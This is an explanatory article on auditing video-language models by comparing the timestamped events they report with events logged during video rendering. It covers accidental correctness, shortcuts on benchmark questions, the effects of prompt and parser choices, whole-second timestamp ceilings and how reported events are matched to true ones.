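# Checking the events a model reports against the events that happened

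## Why a correct answer can rest on wrong events

A video-language model writes text in reply to a question about a video. Software first picks out still frames from the video, often one or two per second, sometimes a fixed number such as 32 spread evenly over the clip, and the model receives only those frames and the question. People use these models to search footage, summarise recordings and answer questions about what happened in them. Developers compare the models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of videos and questions with an answer key.

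The usual benchmark score is final-answer accuracy: the share of questions on which the model's last answer is correct, whatever the model wrote on the way there. If the question is how many times a ball hit a wall and the reply ends with "four", the scorer compares "four" with the key and ignores the rest. Yet the reply often holds more than a number. It may list the hits and give a time for each one, and these are the reported events. The true events are the ones that occurred in the video, with their times, as a program recorded them or as people marked them. A trace audit compares the reported events with the true events, alongside the scoring of the final answer. ("Trace" is the field's word for a step-by-step record.)

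The practice of scoring steps separately from answers comes from work on school mathematics. By 2022 researchers knew that language models solve word problems better when they write out intermediate steps, and that a model can reach the right number through wrong steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured final-answer errors and trace errors on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. They defined trace error as the share of correctly answered problems in which human annotators found at least one wrong step. They measured it because a program that only compares the final answer with the correct integer can't detect a wrong step behind a correct answer.

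Uesato and colleagues trained some models only on whether the final answer was right and others to imitate human solutions. The two groups made final-answer errors at similar rates (23.5 percent and 22.3 percent), but 19.8 percent of the first group's correct answers had a faulty step behind them, compared with 11.4 percent of the second group's. These last two figures are rough because the annotators often disagreed. The best system in the study reduced the share of correct answers with a faulty step to 3.4 percent, from 14.0 percent for the best earlier result.

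Events reported from a video are harder to check than steps in a calculation. Anyone who can do arithmetic can check a calculation step from the page, but a reported wall hit is right only if the ball hit the wall at about the reported time, and the text doesn't show whether it did.

### Four hits, two of them invented

Suppose a 24-second clip shows a ball hitting a wall at 3, 5, 7 and 9 seconds and then lying still. An evaluator asks a model to list the hits and count them. The model lists hits at 3, 5, 14 and 17 seconds and answers "four".

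This reply gets full marks when only the final answer is scored, but not when the trace is audited. Only two of the four reported hits are real. The other two fall in a stretch where nothing moves, and the list omits the hits at 7 and 9 seconds.

The number of true events equals the events the model matched plus the events it missed. The number of reported events equals the events it matched plus the events it invented. The matched events are in both totals, so the error in the count is the number of invented events minus the number of missed events. The count is correct whenever those two numbers are equal. With four true events, for example, both numbers could be zero, two, or four, and if both are four, the model matched none of the true events.

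The clip follows the design in *The Low-Frequency Trap*. Baskar, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a program to render videos of simple events, such as a bouncing ball, so they know when each event occurs. They count a correct answer as accidental when the events the model reported match the true events too poorly. The accidental correctness rate was 15.3 percent for clips with one to three events at a slow pace.

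An answer can be right or wrong and so can a report, which gives four cases.

| | Report matches the true events | Report does not match |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | The model probably found the events and counted them | The report does not support the answer; errors may have cancelled, or the number came from somewhere else |
| **Answer wrong** | The model found the events and went wrong afterwards, most likely in the counting | The model probably missed or invented events, and the count suffered |

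A model can report events correctly and still give a wrong answer. Baskar and colleagues show replies in which Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model, lists all five or six events at the right times and then gives the total as four or five. They also show replies that report only one or two events for a clip that contains eight. Both kinds of reply count as failures under final-answer accuracy, but a developer would want to fix the addition in the first and the event detection in the second.

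A correct answer with a failed report is the easiest case to read too much into. The same model sometimes reports the events in the correct order, but with times that drift too far from the true ones to count as matches. It may have detected all four hits and only timed them wrong. The failed report is no evidence for the answer, but an evaluator should be slower to conclude from it that the model missed the events.

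Even when a model's answer is correct and its report matches the events, the model may not have reached the answer the way the report describes. Report accuracy is agreement between the reported events and what happened in the video. Causal faithfulness is agreement between the report and the process that produced the model's answer. Researchers use "faithful" and "unfaithful" for both. Baskar and colleagues call a report faithful when it matches the true events, and they add that reports are evidence about behaviour and give no direct access to the model's internal computation. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) uses "unfaithful" for correct answers that a model reached by exploiting the answer options, which is a claim about process. A report can have either property without the other. In the ball example, the model may have added two real and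 two invented hits to get four, in which case its report is inaccurate but causally faithful. Another model might settle on "four" from the wording of the question and only afterwards list the four true hits, so its report would be accurate but causally unfaithful. A trace audit measures report accuracy. Testing causal faithfulness requires altering the report or the evidence and checking whether the answer changes.

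### Routes to an unsupported correct answer

Errors can cancel out in real footage as well as in invented examples. *VCR-Bench* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,034 questions about 859 videos, each with reference steps that people had checked. One question asks how many news anchors appear in a report about a fire at a shredding facility. The correct answer is two: a man who opens the report and a woman who appears in the studio at about 2:10. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight model, counted the man at the desk and a man in a suit in a warehouse, and stated that nobody else in the video looked like an anchor. It chose "2", which was correct because the man it wrongly counted made up for the woman it missed.

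One case cannot show how common this is. Across the models they tested, Qi and colleagues found a strong correlation (r = 0.89) between the quality of a model's steps and its final-answer accuracy, and they conclude that better steps lead to better answers. That may be true on average, but the correlation compares whole models, and a stronger model can do better on both measures while still producing many individual answers like the one about the anchors. The correlation also reflects how much a model writes. LLaVA-Video-7B, for instance, had fairly good accuracy for its size but a low step score, largely because it wrote only one or two steps.

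A model can guess a count correctly without detecting any events. Counts in short clips tend to be small, so a model that always answers "two" will be right fairly often. If equal numbers of clips contain one, two and three events, it will be right a third of the time. *TOC-Bench* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) put 300 counting questions to 23 models and allowed the answers 2, 3, 4 and "5 or more", so random choice would get 25 percent right. One model received a single frame per video, which cannot show how many times an object came back into view. It scored 28.3 percent, which is within the range expected from chance over 300 questions. People scored 84.0 percent. GPT-5.5 had 32 frames in which to look for the repetitions but scored 18.3 percent, so final-answer accuracy alone places it below a model that could not have observed them.

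It is harder to detect when a model relies on knowledge of how such scenes usually go, because most ordinary videos follow the usual course. In *What Happens When*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of events from an instructional video and asked them to put the events in the order they occurred. In one video, somebody arranges stones in a circle around pine needles, lights the needles, and then looks at the ashes. GPT-4o ordered the three events correctly. The researchers then swapped the first and last segments, so that the ashes came first, and GPT-4o still gave the original order.

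Ahn and colleagues repeated this with three models and two collections of videos, each video containing three to six events. On the first collection, GPT-4o gave the exact order for 40.8 percent of the original videos and 2.1 percent of the videos whose events had been shuffled out of their usual order. To see whether reliance on the usual order explained the drop, they took the videos that a model had ordered correctly before the shuffle and incorrectly after it, and counted how often the model gave the same order both times. It did so for 78 to 93 percent of these videos, depending on the model and the collection. A model that was simply confused by the shuffled video would have given some other wrong order much more often.

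These models did have some general ability to order events. The same researchers built a benchmark, VECTOR, by joining short clips of unrelated actions, so that the events have no usual order. GPT-4o listed four events in exactly the right order 80 percent of the time, and eight events 52 percent of the time. The clips show very distinct actions with hard cuts between them, which probably makes the task easier than ordering the stages of a recipe. Still, both scores are far above 2.1 percent, and the natural reading is that a model can report the order of a familiar story instead of the order the frames show. GPT-4o and the other two models in the comparison date from 2024, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems.

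A model that reports events in the order it expects, rather than the order shown, can still answer correctly on normal videos because the two orders agree. A test for this problem needs videos in which they differ. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) describes such a test, which rearranges segments of cooking videos and asks about the first action, the last action and the whole sequence. The test also uses black frames and unrelated footage, where the correct answer is that the video is blank or that the action never occurs.

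Ahn and colleagues also tested how much existing benchmarks depend on the order of events. They ran two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, on eight established benchmarks, first with the frames in order and then scrambled. The models kept between 82.7 and 104.4 percent of their original accuracy, so in some cases they did slightly better on the scrambled video. The largest losses came on TVBench, whose designers set out to make temporal order matter. Most of the correct answers on these benchmarks evidently did not require seeing the events in sequence.

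A model may answer a question about a video correctly from a single frame, without seeing the events themselves. A scoreboard in one frame shows the number of goals, and a finished cake implies that somebody baked it. When Qi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question and one frame, it answered 25.2 percent correctly, compared with 51.7 percent with the full video and 13.8 percent with no picture. GPT-4o scored 21.6, 46.9 and 9.8 percent under the same three conditions. For both models, the gain over no picture was a little under a third as large with one frame as with the full video.

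The low scores without any picture need careful interpretation. About half of those questions are open-ended, which leaves less room for a lucky guess among options. Refusals can also lower a model's score without the video, making it look as though the model needs the video. The makers of VideoMME, a widely used benchmark, had reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored under 15 percent on it from text alone. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reported 41.4 percent for the same model, apparently because a small change in the prompt led it to answer where it had previously declined.

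Even recent models can answer many multiple-choice questions about video from the text alone. Piercy and colleagues ran Gemini 3.6 Flash on six benchmarks without the video, and it kept about half of its accuracy on average. On EgoSchema, a set of questions about first-person video with five options each, it scored 47.6 percent without the video and 80.6 percent with it. Random guessing would score 20 percent. Without the video, the model kept 29 percent of its advantage over random guessing, with a range from 12 percent on one benchmark to 45 percent on EgoSchema. Replacing the video with a black screen gave almost the same scores as removing it. When the researchers showed the video but hid the question and options, accuracy fell to roughly chance, so the information the model used without the video came from the wording.

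*DementiaCare-Bench* (2026), a video benchmark about the care of people with dementia, is an extreme case. The four models that scored best from text alone got between 82.3 and 84.8 percent, and none gained more than 0.3 points when frames were added. Qwen3-VL-32B answered every question on clinical safety correctly from text. Those questions are about what a caregiver should do in principle, which a model can learn from medical texts without any information about what happened in the clip.

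### Removing the questions that do not need the video

These shortcuts depend on the particular set of questions, and careful construction can remove many of them. On *TimeBlind* (2026), a benchmark that tests fine distinctions in time, GPT-5 scored 52.2 percent with one random frame, 47.3 percent with no picture and 49.6 percent with shuffled frames, all close to chance.

Chen and colleagues tried to filter out questions that a model can answer without following the events. They used software to track objects in real videos and generated 45,527 questions from the resulting timelines, such as when a cup disappears or how often an apple comes back into view. Then they tested one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, in three rounds. In the first round, the model received only the question and the permitted answers, and they discarded any question it got right. In the second, it received individual frames, one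 at a time, and they discarded questions it answered correctly often enough. In the third, it received a sequence of frames twice, once in order and once shuffled, and they discarded questions it got right both times. This left 17,900 questions, or 39 percent.

The share of questions that can be answered without watching the video is probably well below the 61 percent that the filter discarded. The filter is deliberately harsh. A model that picks at random gets a quarter of the four-option questions and half of the two-option questions right in the first round alone, and the filter discards all of them, so it must have removed many sound questions by chance.

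The filter's results also depend on the model used to run it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining questions may be harder for Qwen models, and the effect could be strong for counting. If Qwen3-VL-8B tends to answer "2" when it has no video, the filter removes most questions whose true answer is 2, and any model with the same tendency will do badly on the rest. This may partly explain two odd results on the 300 counting questions. Video-R1-7B got none right, which would almost never happen by random guessing, and GPT-5.5 scored below chance. The comparison between GPT-5.5 and the one-frame model is therefore better evidence that guesses can score points than evidence of which model counts better.

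Even a perfect filter would not prevent cancelling errors. The question about the ball requires the video, requires more than one frame, and has no usual answer that a model could guess, so it should pass all three rounds. A model could receive every frame in the right order, miss two hits, invent two others, and still be marked correct. To catch this, an evaluator needs the model's list of hits and a reliable record of when the ball struck the wall.

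## Recording the true events while the video is made

Baskar and colleagues set the time of each event, such as a ball hitting a wall, in the program that renders their clips. The program takes the task, the number of events, their rate, and a random seed, which fixes its random choices so that the same inputs always give the same video. A scheduler turns the count and the rate into a list of times. At 1 Hz, or one event per second, three events might fall at 5, 6 and 7 seconds. Manim, a Python library for mathematical animation, then draws the scene so that each event happens on schedule. Baskar and colleagues chose Manim because it controls the picture frame by frame, without compression artefacts or jitter in the timing. As the program builds the scene, it logs each event on one line, with the time, the type of event, the state before and after it, and a running count. The log exists before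 any model receives the video, and in the standard test the model is not given the log.

### A complete trace

This log is an executable trace. Here is an invented example with the same five fields, for a clip in which a highlight moves between nodes A, B and C of a diagram.

| Time (s) | Event type | State before | State after | Running count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | transition | A | B | 1 |
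| 6.0 | transition | B | C | 2 |
| 7.0 | transition | C | A | 3 |

To replay the trace, a program starts in state A with a count of zero and reads the lines in order. The first line changes the state to B and the count to 1, the second changes them to C and 2, and the third to A and 3. The question for this clip would be "How many state transitions occurred in the video?", and the final count, 3, is the answer. The trace is executable, meaning that a program can run it and get the answer without anybody interpreting it. For a clip with no events, the trace is empty and the replay returns zero.

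A replay can also expose some mistakes in the record. If the line for 6 seconds were missing, the state would be B after the first line, but the next line would start from C, and the count would jump from 1 to 3. The same trace gives the answers to other questions, such as which node was highlighted at 6.5 seconds (C). The events matter as well as the end state because the clip starts and finishes on A, and a model that compared only the first and last frames would find no change.

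The term "executable" is slightly too strong for counting, because the running count in the last line is already the answer, as is the number of lines. Replay is more useful when later events can cancel earlier ones, as in some of the text-based tests described below.

### Three tasks on one grid

Baskar and colleagues use the generator for three tasks. In Bounce Ball, an event is the ball hitting a wall. In Blinking, it is a pulse in which an object lights up. In State Machine, it is a change from one category to another, like the moving highlight above. The log also records a task-specific detail, such as which wall the ball hit or which state came next, so an evaluator can tell when a model reports the right time but the wrong event.

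The tasks differ in how long evidence of an event stays on screen. A new state remains visible until the next transition, so a frame from half a second later still shows that something changed. Frames after a blink show no trace of it. A wall contact lasts only an instant, but the ball's new direction afterward is a clue that it happened.

Each video has 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10 or 12 events. The rate runs from 0.5 to 4 Hz in steps of 0.5, which gives eight rates. Nine positive counts at eight rates make 72 combinations, or cells, and each cell has ten videos with different seeds. Ten more videos contain no events and so have no rate. That makes 730 videos per task and 2,190 altogether. The videos without events test whether a model reports events when nothing happens, but they can't enter the scores for the reported events, because the share of true events matched is undefined when there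 are none.

Each positive count appears in 80 of the 730 videos, so a model that always guessed the same one would score only 11 percent.

The seed changes the colours, the shapes, the ball's path, the starting state, the orientation and the delay before the first event, but not the number of events or the gaps between them. A model that can only handle one colour or one layout should therefore fail on some of the ten videos in a cell. With only ten videos, a model that gets eight right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 49 to 94 percent, so a single cell is weak evidence and the pattern across neighbouring cells is more reliable.

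Every clip lasts 24 seconds, whatever the count. The events take roughly the count divided by the rate, so three events at 1 Hz take about 3 seconds and twelve take about 12. Still frames before and after the events fill the remaining time, and the seed sets how much goes on each side. Raising the count at a fixed rate also lengthens the stretch a model has to follow. If accuracy is lower with twelve events than with three, the extra events may be the cause, or the model may lose track over the longer stretch.

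A faster rate doesn't solve this. Twelve events at 4 Hz fit into the same 3 seconds as three events at 1 Hz, but they come four times as fast. When events are evenly spaced, any two of count, rate and span determine the third, so changing one always changes at least one other. Baskar and colleagues accept this and describe the grid as a measure of event load and span together, rather than of pure counting.

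Two cases in the grid need separate care. Twelve events at 0.5 Hz fill the whole 24 seconds, so the seed can barely shift the start, and all ten videos must have nearly the same event times. A clip with one event has no gap between events for the rate to control, yet Gemini 3.6 Flash was reliable on single wall contacts at 0.5 Hz and unreliable at every faster setting. The rate setting probably also changes something else, such as the speed of the ball.

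### Older records, and the same method in text

Earlier programs have also drawn scenes and kept the facts about them. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) generated 100,000 still images of simple solid shapes. A program rendered each image from a list of objects with their colours, sizes, materials and positions. Each question was also a small program. For "How many red things are there?", the program took all the objects, kept the red ones and counted them. Running it on the list gave the answer without using the picture.

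*CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to video. A physics engine simulated objects sliding across a table and colliding, and a graphics program turned the simulations into 20,000 five-second clips. The record held each object's motion and the times when objects entered, left or collided. Each simulation lasted seven seconds, so the record also covered the two seconds after the clip ended. Yi and colleagues used those two seconds for questions about what would happen next.

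A precise record of events in synthetic video existed by 2019, but Yi and colleagues scored their baseline models only on answers. Those models chose from a set of possible answers and did not list events, so there were no reported events to compare with the record. A trace audit became practical once models could describe a video in free-form text and attach times to what they described.

*MORSE-500* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the current design and shares several authors with *The Low-Frequency Trap*. It has 500 scripted clips that test six kinds of reasoning, from spatial to mathematical. A script can make a harder version of a clip when models improve. The project page for the University of Maryland benchmark gives the example of a frozen-lake maze, which the makers can enlarge, cover in fog, or show through a smaller visible area. They also put the questions inside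 the video, so a model can't answer from a separate text prompt.

A script records what the viewer sees only when its code places each event directly. Some MORSE-500 clips come from ordinary animation code, but others use generative video models or real footage. A generative model prompted for three bounces may produce two, and the script would still contain the number three. In any case, Baskar and colleagues point out that earlier programmatic benchmarks mostly scored the final answer.

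The closest work outside video, *EvolveScaler* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), uses only text. It generates long logs in which later records can change or cancel earlier ones, and asks a model about the resulting state. In one example, a warehouse log has 14 records, six of which concern outgoing stock. Those six add up to 295 units, but the correct total is 175, because one record of 80 units belongs to a drill and another of 40 comes from a scan that staff retracted. A program computes the correct total by replaying the log under rules that exclude both records. To find how much stock would have gone out without the night crew, the program removes that crew's records and replays the rest, which gives 55.

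Zhao and colleagues scaled this up to 117 kinds of log, with between about 7 and 1,200 events in each sample. People wrote the rules for each kind, and a language model turned the rules into a simulator. Replay computes every answer, but the language model could still misread a rule and produce a simulator that makes the same mistake every time, which checking that two replays agree would not reveal. Zhao and colleagues therefore test each simulator against constraints people set, such as that a refund can't exceed the payment. Annotators inspected 117 random samples and found no errors, but the error rate could still be as high as about 2.5 percent.

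A replay can compute more in EvolveScaler than in the video generator. However, Zhao and colleagues score only the final answer, against a checklist of facts it should contain, so they do not audit the trace.

### Exact times in simple scenes

An evaluator who records events during rendering gets more accurate times than a human marker could. At 4 Hz the events are a quarter of a second apart, so a person who marked one an eighth of a second late would place it halfway to the next. The record also includes events that fall between the frames supplied to the model, which a person working from those frames would miss. Recording also avoids the annotator disagreement that made the figures for faulty steps in school mathematics so rough. Two people may disagree about whether a blurred ball touched the wall, but the evaluator already has the answer from the scheduler.

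The record can still contain mistakes. Baskar and colleagues had to remove repeated entries from the logs before scoring, and one of their totals is lower than expected. The positive counts on the grid add up to 51, so eight rates, ten seeds and three tasks should give 12,240 events. The videos made for Gemini contain exactly that number, but a second set with the same design, made for the open-weight models, contains 12,223. Baskar and colleagues note that the two sets differ slightly. The 17 missing events are too few to affect any conclusion. An advantage of this method is that anyone can check the total, which isn't possible with hand-marked footage because there is no expected total to compare against.

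If the published clips end up in a model's training data, an evaluator can also easily change the seeds and render another set. This protects against a model that has memorised particular videos, but much less against one trained on the generator's output, because the tasks, counts and regular rhythm stay the same. Johnson and colleagues similarly warned in 2016 that a system built by hand around CLEVR's small world of shapes might score well but be no use on real images. They wanted people to use CLEVR alongside other tests.

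The warning applies here because the scenes have no clutter or camera movement, and nothing blocks the view. A few lines of code that compare neighbouring frames could probably count the state transitions perfectly. Success on these clips is therefore weak evidence that a model can follow a busy street, but failure is more informative because a messy background can't explain it. Baskar and colleagues also tested about 150 natural clips of repeated exercises, but they had no executable traces for them and could score only the final count. Checking the events in such footage requires people to mark them.

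Even spacing weakens a trace audit because a model can guess events it did not detect. After detecting events at 5 and 6 seconds, it can guess that the next ones come at 7 and 8. If it also knows roughly when the sequence ends, it can write a list that matches every true event after detecting only a few. Irregular gaps would make this much harder. They would also make count, rate and span less dependent on one another, so adding them seems an obvious next step for the generator.

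Someone must also decide what counts as an event, and a precise log can hide how arbitrary that decision is. Johnson and colleagues faced this problem with the word "behind", which people use differently depending on the scene. They defined it with a geometric rule based on the camera's direction. The rule gave every question a definite answer, though not necessarily the one a person would give.

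Counting tasks raise similar questions. A ball that lands in a corner touches two walls at once, which could count as one contact or two. A blink might mean that a light comes on or that it goes off. In State Machine, a clip that shows four states in a row has three transitions. A model that counts the states will answer four and will probably list an extra event at the start. That event would count as invented when checked against the log, even though the model had followed the whole sequence and only used a different definition of "transition" from the programmer's.

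## Asking a model for its events and reading the reply

The renderer's log gives an evaluator the true events, but the evaluator has to ask the model for the reported ones. Baskar and colleagues pose one short question per task, such as "How many times did the ball contact the walls?", and then tell the model to watch carefully and track every event. The reply should open with a ledger that gives each event's time in seconds, its type and the running count, and end with the final answer in a box so that a program can find it.

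The instruction shows a boxed 4 as an example. A model could copy it, but the same example appears in every prompt compared on these tasks.

### What the parser keeps

A program called a parser then reads the reply. It takes the final integer as the answer and marks the answer wrong if it can't find one. It counts only explicit times as reported events. A phrase like "the third hit" or a final count of four doesn't qualify, because Baskar and colleagues don't want to credit a model with times it never gave. They also merge times within 0.1 seconds of each other, so that one hit doesn't count twice when the model mentions it again.

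Here is an invented reply for the clip in which a ball hits a wall at 3, 5, 7 and 9 seconds, and what these rules would extract from it.

| Line in the reply | What the parser keeps |
|---|---|
| 00:03, ball hits right wall, count 1 | An event at 3 seconds |
| 00:05, ball hits left wall, count 2 | An event at 5 seconds |
| Soon after, ball hits right wall again, count 3 | Nothing, because the line has no time |
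| 00:09, ball hits left wall, count 4 | An event at 9 seconds |
| The last hit, at 00:09, is the softest | Nothing new, because 9 seconds is already on the list |
| Final answer: 4 | The answer 4 |

The model listed four hits, but the parser found only three because one line lacked a time. Those three are still close enough to the true events to support the answer. If another line had lacked a time, the audit would have classed the answer as accidentally correct.

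The parser's rules differ between models. For Gemini, it looks for times in minutes and seconds, although the prompt asks for seconds. The open-weight models wrote freer prose, so for them it also accepts decimal seconds that follow a word such as "at", "from" or "frame". This rule can count times as events when they aren't. If a model writes that the ball lies still from 10.0 seconds, the parser adds an event at 10 seconds, although the model reported that nothing happened then.

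### Five prompts, the same accuracy

Baskar and colleagues tried the ledger prompt and four others on Gemini 3.6 Flash, each on the 730 wall-contact videos. The direct prompt asked only for a final answer in a box. The verification prompt asked for a list of events with approximate times, then a check of that list for missed, merged or double-counted events, then the answer. The thinking prompt asked for a frame-by-frame analysis and a count, without mentioning times. The role prompt told the model that it was an expert auditor of video events and asked it to log every visual change with a time.

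In the results below, the reporting ratio is the number of reported events divided by the number of true events. F1 combines the two match columns into one score, which is high only when both are high. An answer counts as accidentally correct when it is right but the F1 of its report is below 0.80.

| Prompt | Final-answer accuracy | Reporting ratio | Reported events that match | True events matched | F1 | Accidentally correct |
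|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 20.3% | 0.40 | 15.9% | 9.5% | 10.1% | 18.2% |
| Ledger | 19.6% | 0.71 | 59.2% | 31.5% | 36.6% | 3.9% |
| Direct | 20.4% | 1.16 | 45.6% | 40.2% | 38.5% | 7.5% |
| Role | 19.3% | 1.52 | 37.2% | 44.9% | 37.6% | 10.8% |
| Thinking | 19.5% | 2.13 | 33.8% | 48.5% | 36.9% | 14.3% |

Accuracy barely differed between prompts. The best and worst were about eight videos apart out of 730, which is well within chance. The reports differed much more, with Gemini giving over five times as many timestamps per true event under the thinking prompt as under the verification prompt.

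So a trace score depends on the prompt and the parser as well as the model. Somebody who ran only the ledger prompt would conclude that Gemini under-reports wall contacts and rarely gets a count right by accident, whereas the thinking prompt alone would suggest that it reports many contacts that didn't happen and that most of its correct counts are accidental. The videos were the same for both prompts, and accuracy differed by only a fraction of a point.

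F1 hides some of this. Four of the five prompts have an F1 between 36.6 and 38.5 percent, but their reporting ratios range from 0.71 to 2.13. A longer list includes more true events and more false ones, and the two effects roughly cancel in F1. An evaluator who publishes F1 without the reporting ratio would miss this difference.

The direct prompt had the highest F1, even though it didn't ask for events. It asked for a boxed answer but didn't rule out an explanation, and Gemini listed events anyway, at slightly more than one per true event. Asking for a ledger made the list shorter and more accurate, but it covered fewer of the true events. For their separate test on exercise videos, Baskar and colleagues used a stricter version of the direct prompt that told the model to reply with only a number.

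The verification prompt's F1 of 10.1 percent is harder to interpret. Gemini may list events badly when it also has to check them, or the parser may have failed to read the times in many of its replies. A reply with no readable times scores zero on both F1 and the share of matching reports, so many such replies would lower both averages. The prompt asked for approximate times, and if Gemini answered with phrases like "around 5 s", a parser that looks for minutes and seconds would have found nothing. This second explanation fits the low figures, but the published averages can't confirm it.

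### Missing times and surplus times

Three open-weight models in the InternVL3.5 family gave no readable times in any reply. They therefore scored zero on every measure of their reported events, though they gave the correct final answer for 14.7 to 18.2 percent of the videos. Baskar and colleagues warn that the zeros reflect the format of the replies and don't establish that the models observed no events. They add that a fair comparison between models would need a common prompt for structured output. On wall contacts, InternVL3.5-8B gave no readable times even with the verification prompt.

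When every report has an F1 of zero, every correct count of one or more is accidental by definition, so the accidental correctness rate measures only how often the model's count was right. For InternVL3.5-8B, accuracy and the accidental correctness rate are both 15.5 percent. For the 38B version, the published accuracy is 18.2 percent and the accidental correctness rate is 13.8 percent. Accuracy includes the thirty videos without events and the accidental correctness rate doesn't, but that could explain only about 1.4 points of the gap. One of the two figures is probably wrong, or they cover different sets of videos.

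GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, gives the clearest demonstration because its reports were good when it was asked for them. At two frames per second, its accuracy was 34.9 percent with the ledger prompt and 35.5 percent with the direct prompt, but its F1 was 60.7 percent with the ledger prompt and only 1.4 percent with the direct prompt. The reporting ratio with the direct prompt was 0.01, so the replies contained almost no times. As a result, 34.1 percent of all trials counted as accidentally correct, which is nearly every correct answer the model gave. That is about 12 points more than the 21.9 percent with the ledger prompt, and the difference arises because the model wasn't asked to report events.

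The direct prompt led Gemini to fill its replies with times and GPT-5.6 Sol to leave them out. An evaluator who used that prompt to compare the models would be measuring how verbose each one is.

Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model, had the reverse problem and reported too many events. Its reporting ratio across the three tasks was 13.04, so for the average video it gave 13 event times for each true event. In total, it reported about 91,000 event times for 12,223 true events, or 42 per 24-second clip. A minority of replies with very long lists probably supplied most of these, because 21 percent of the reported times matched a true event when averaged over videos, but fewer than 3 percent did in the pooled totals.

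Some of these surplus times may come from how the Qwen3-VL models receive video. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes putting a short text with the time, such as "3.0 seconds", before each piece of video. The model's input is therefore full of times in nearly the format the parser accepts. A model that narrated the clip piece by piece and copied each time would produce a long list without claiming that anything happened at most of those times. Nobody has shown that Qwen3-VL-8B did this, but it would explain the length of the list better than a belief that the ball hit the wall 42 times.

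The prompt mattered even more for this model than for Gemini. On wall contacts, its reporting ratio fell from 28.76 with the direct prompt to 0.26 with the verification prompt, while F1 moved only from 13.0 to 13.4 percent and accuracy from 12.4 to 13.5 percent. A version of the model trained to reason at length before answering had a ratio of 0.17 when asked to think step by step, compared with 18.69 for the standard version. The reasoning version may have included times in its reasoning but left them out of the visible reply, which is all the parser reads.

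Evaluators have the same difficulty when they ask for a single stretch of time. *From Overhead to Memory* (2026) tests ways of compressing long videos for a model. It asks the model when a described scene starts and ends, and gives no credit for a reply the parser can't read. One prompt worked for Qwen3-VL but often got incomplete replies from the newer Qwen3.5, so the researchers used a different one for that model. They chose the prompts by how well the uncompressed models did on training videos.

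Choosing each model's prompt in this way, on videos outside the test, seems a reasonable fix. The models no longer get identical wording, but the results better reflect what each can report. Evaluators should also publish the share of replies with no readable time separately. At present, a missing report and a completely wrong one both score zero, although they need different fixes.

### A clock with whole seconds

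A readable time can still be too coarse. According to Google's *Video understanding*, a guide for developers who use the Gemini models, the default processing takes one frame per second and adds a time every second, and developers should refer to moments in minutes and seconds. The cloud-platform edition of the guide ties the format to the frame rate, with whole seconds at one frame per second or below and thousandths of a second above that. Baskar and colleagues supplied Gemini with about one frame per second, so its times should be in whole seconds.

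Suppose Gemini wrote times in whole seconds. Twelve wall contacts at 4 Hz, the first at 5.0 seconds and the last at 7.75, all fall within seconds 5, 6 and 7. A model that detected every contact would write twelve entries with only three different times. The parser merges the repeats and keeps three events, so the reporting ratio is 3 divided by 12, or 0.25, even though the model missed none of the contacts.

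N events at F per second take about N/F seconds. If the list can hold only one event per second, it holds about N/F events, and dividing by N gives a reporting ratio of about 1/F. For the four fastest rates on the grid (2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4 Hz), this ratio is 0.40, 0.33, 0.29 and 0.25, which average 0.32. Baskar and colleagues observed a ratio of 0.28 at those rates for videos with five or more events.

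The limit of 1/F is slightly too strict, because a sequence usually begins and ends partway through a second. If the twelve contacts started at 5.5 seconds, they would fall in four different seconds. Counting the partial seconds at both ends raises the average to about 0.41 for these videos. Neither limit applies to times a model invents outside the active stretch, but an accurate list has no such times.

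This calculation follows from the published definitions, but Baskar and colleagues don't report it. They interpret the ratio of 0.28 to mean that the model omitted or merged most of the events. With a whole-second clock, though, the maximum ratio is about 0.41, so 0.28 should be compared with that rather than with 1. For the slow half of the grid, from 0.5 to 2 Hz, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 0.82, and the observed ratio was 0.57. Gemini therefore reported roughly 70 percent of the maximum possible with that clock in both halves. Dividing one average by another is crude, but on these figures the clock alone could account for most of the drop from 0.57 to 0.28.

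Whole-second timestamps also affect how the audit classifies answers. In the fast videos with five or more events, a list in whole seconds can match at most three events out of five, which gives an F1 of 0.75 even if every entry is right. No report can reach 0.80, so the audit must count every correct answer for these videos as accidental, whatever the model detected.

These results don't show that Gemini detected the fast events. The clock doesn't restrict the final answer, yet only 0.2 percent of the final answers in that region were correct, or about one video in 600. At one frame per second, most of the contacts fell between frames. The frames and the clock impose the same limit of one per second, so the reporting ratio can't distinguish events the model failed to detect from events it had no way to write down.

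The argument depends on the replies having no fractions of a second. The description of the parser suggests they have none, since it mentions decimal seconds only for the open-weight models, but it doesn't rule out minutes-and-seconds entries with decimals. If Gemini wrote such entries and the parser kept the decimals, there is no ceiling, and the low ratio is evidence of omitted events. The raw replies would show whether Gemini wrote any decimals.

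An evaluator can avoid the problem by asking for times in fractions of a second and supplying frames often enough to justify that precision. The ledger's running count also offers a partial remedy, but the parser doesn't use it. If one line ends with a count of 2 and the next has the time 00:05 and a count of 4, the model has reported two events in that second, and a parser that read the count could keep both.

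## Matching reported events to true events, and scoring both with the answer

An evaluator with a list of reported times and a log of true ones must decide which event, if any, each reported time refers to. A hit reported at 5.4 seconds probably refers to the hit at 5.0, but it could also be a badly timed report of the hit at 6.0, or the model could have made it up. Baskar and colleagues decide these cases with a fixed rule, and every score for a report depends on that rule.

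### Pairing the times

A program first finds every candidate pair, meaning a reported time and a true time that differ by at most 1/(2F) seconds, where F is the number of events per second. This tolerance is half the gap between neighbouring events, so a reported time can be off by up to 1.0 second at 0.5 Hz but only 0.125 seconds at 4 Hz.

The program then selects as many pairs as possible from the candidates, using each reported time and each true event at most once. If several selections tie for the most pairs, it takes the one with the smallest total time error.

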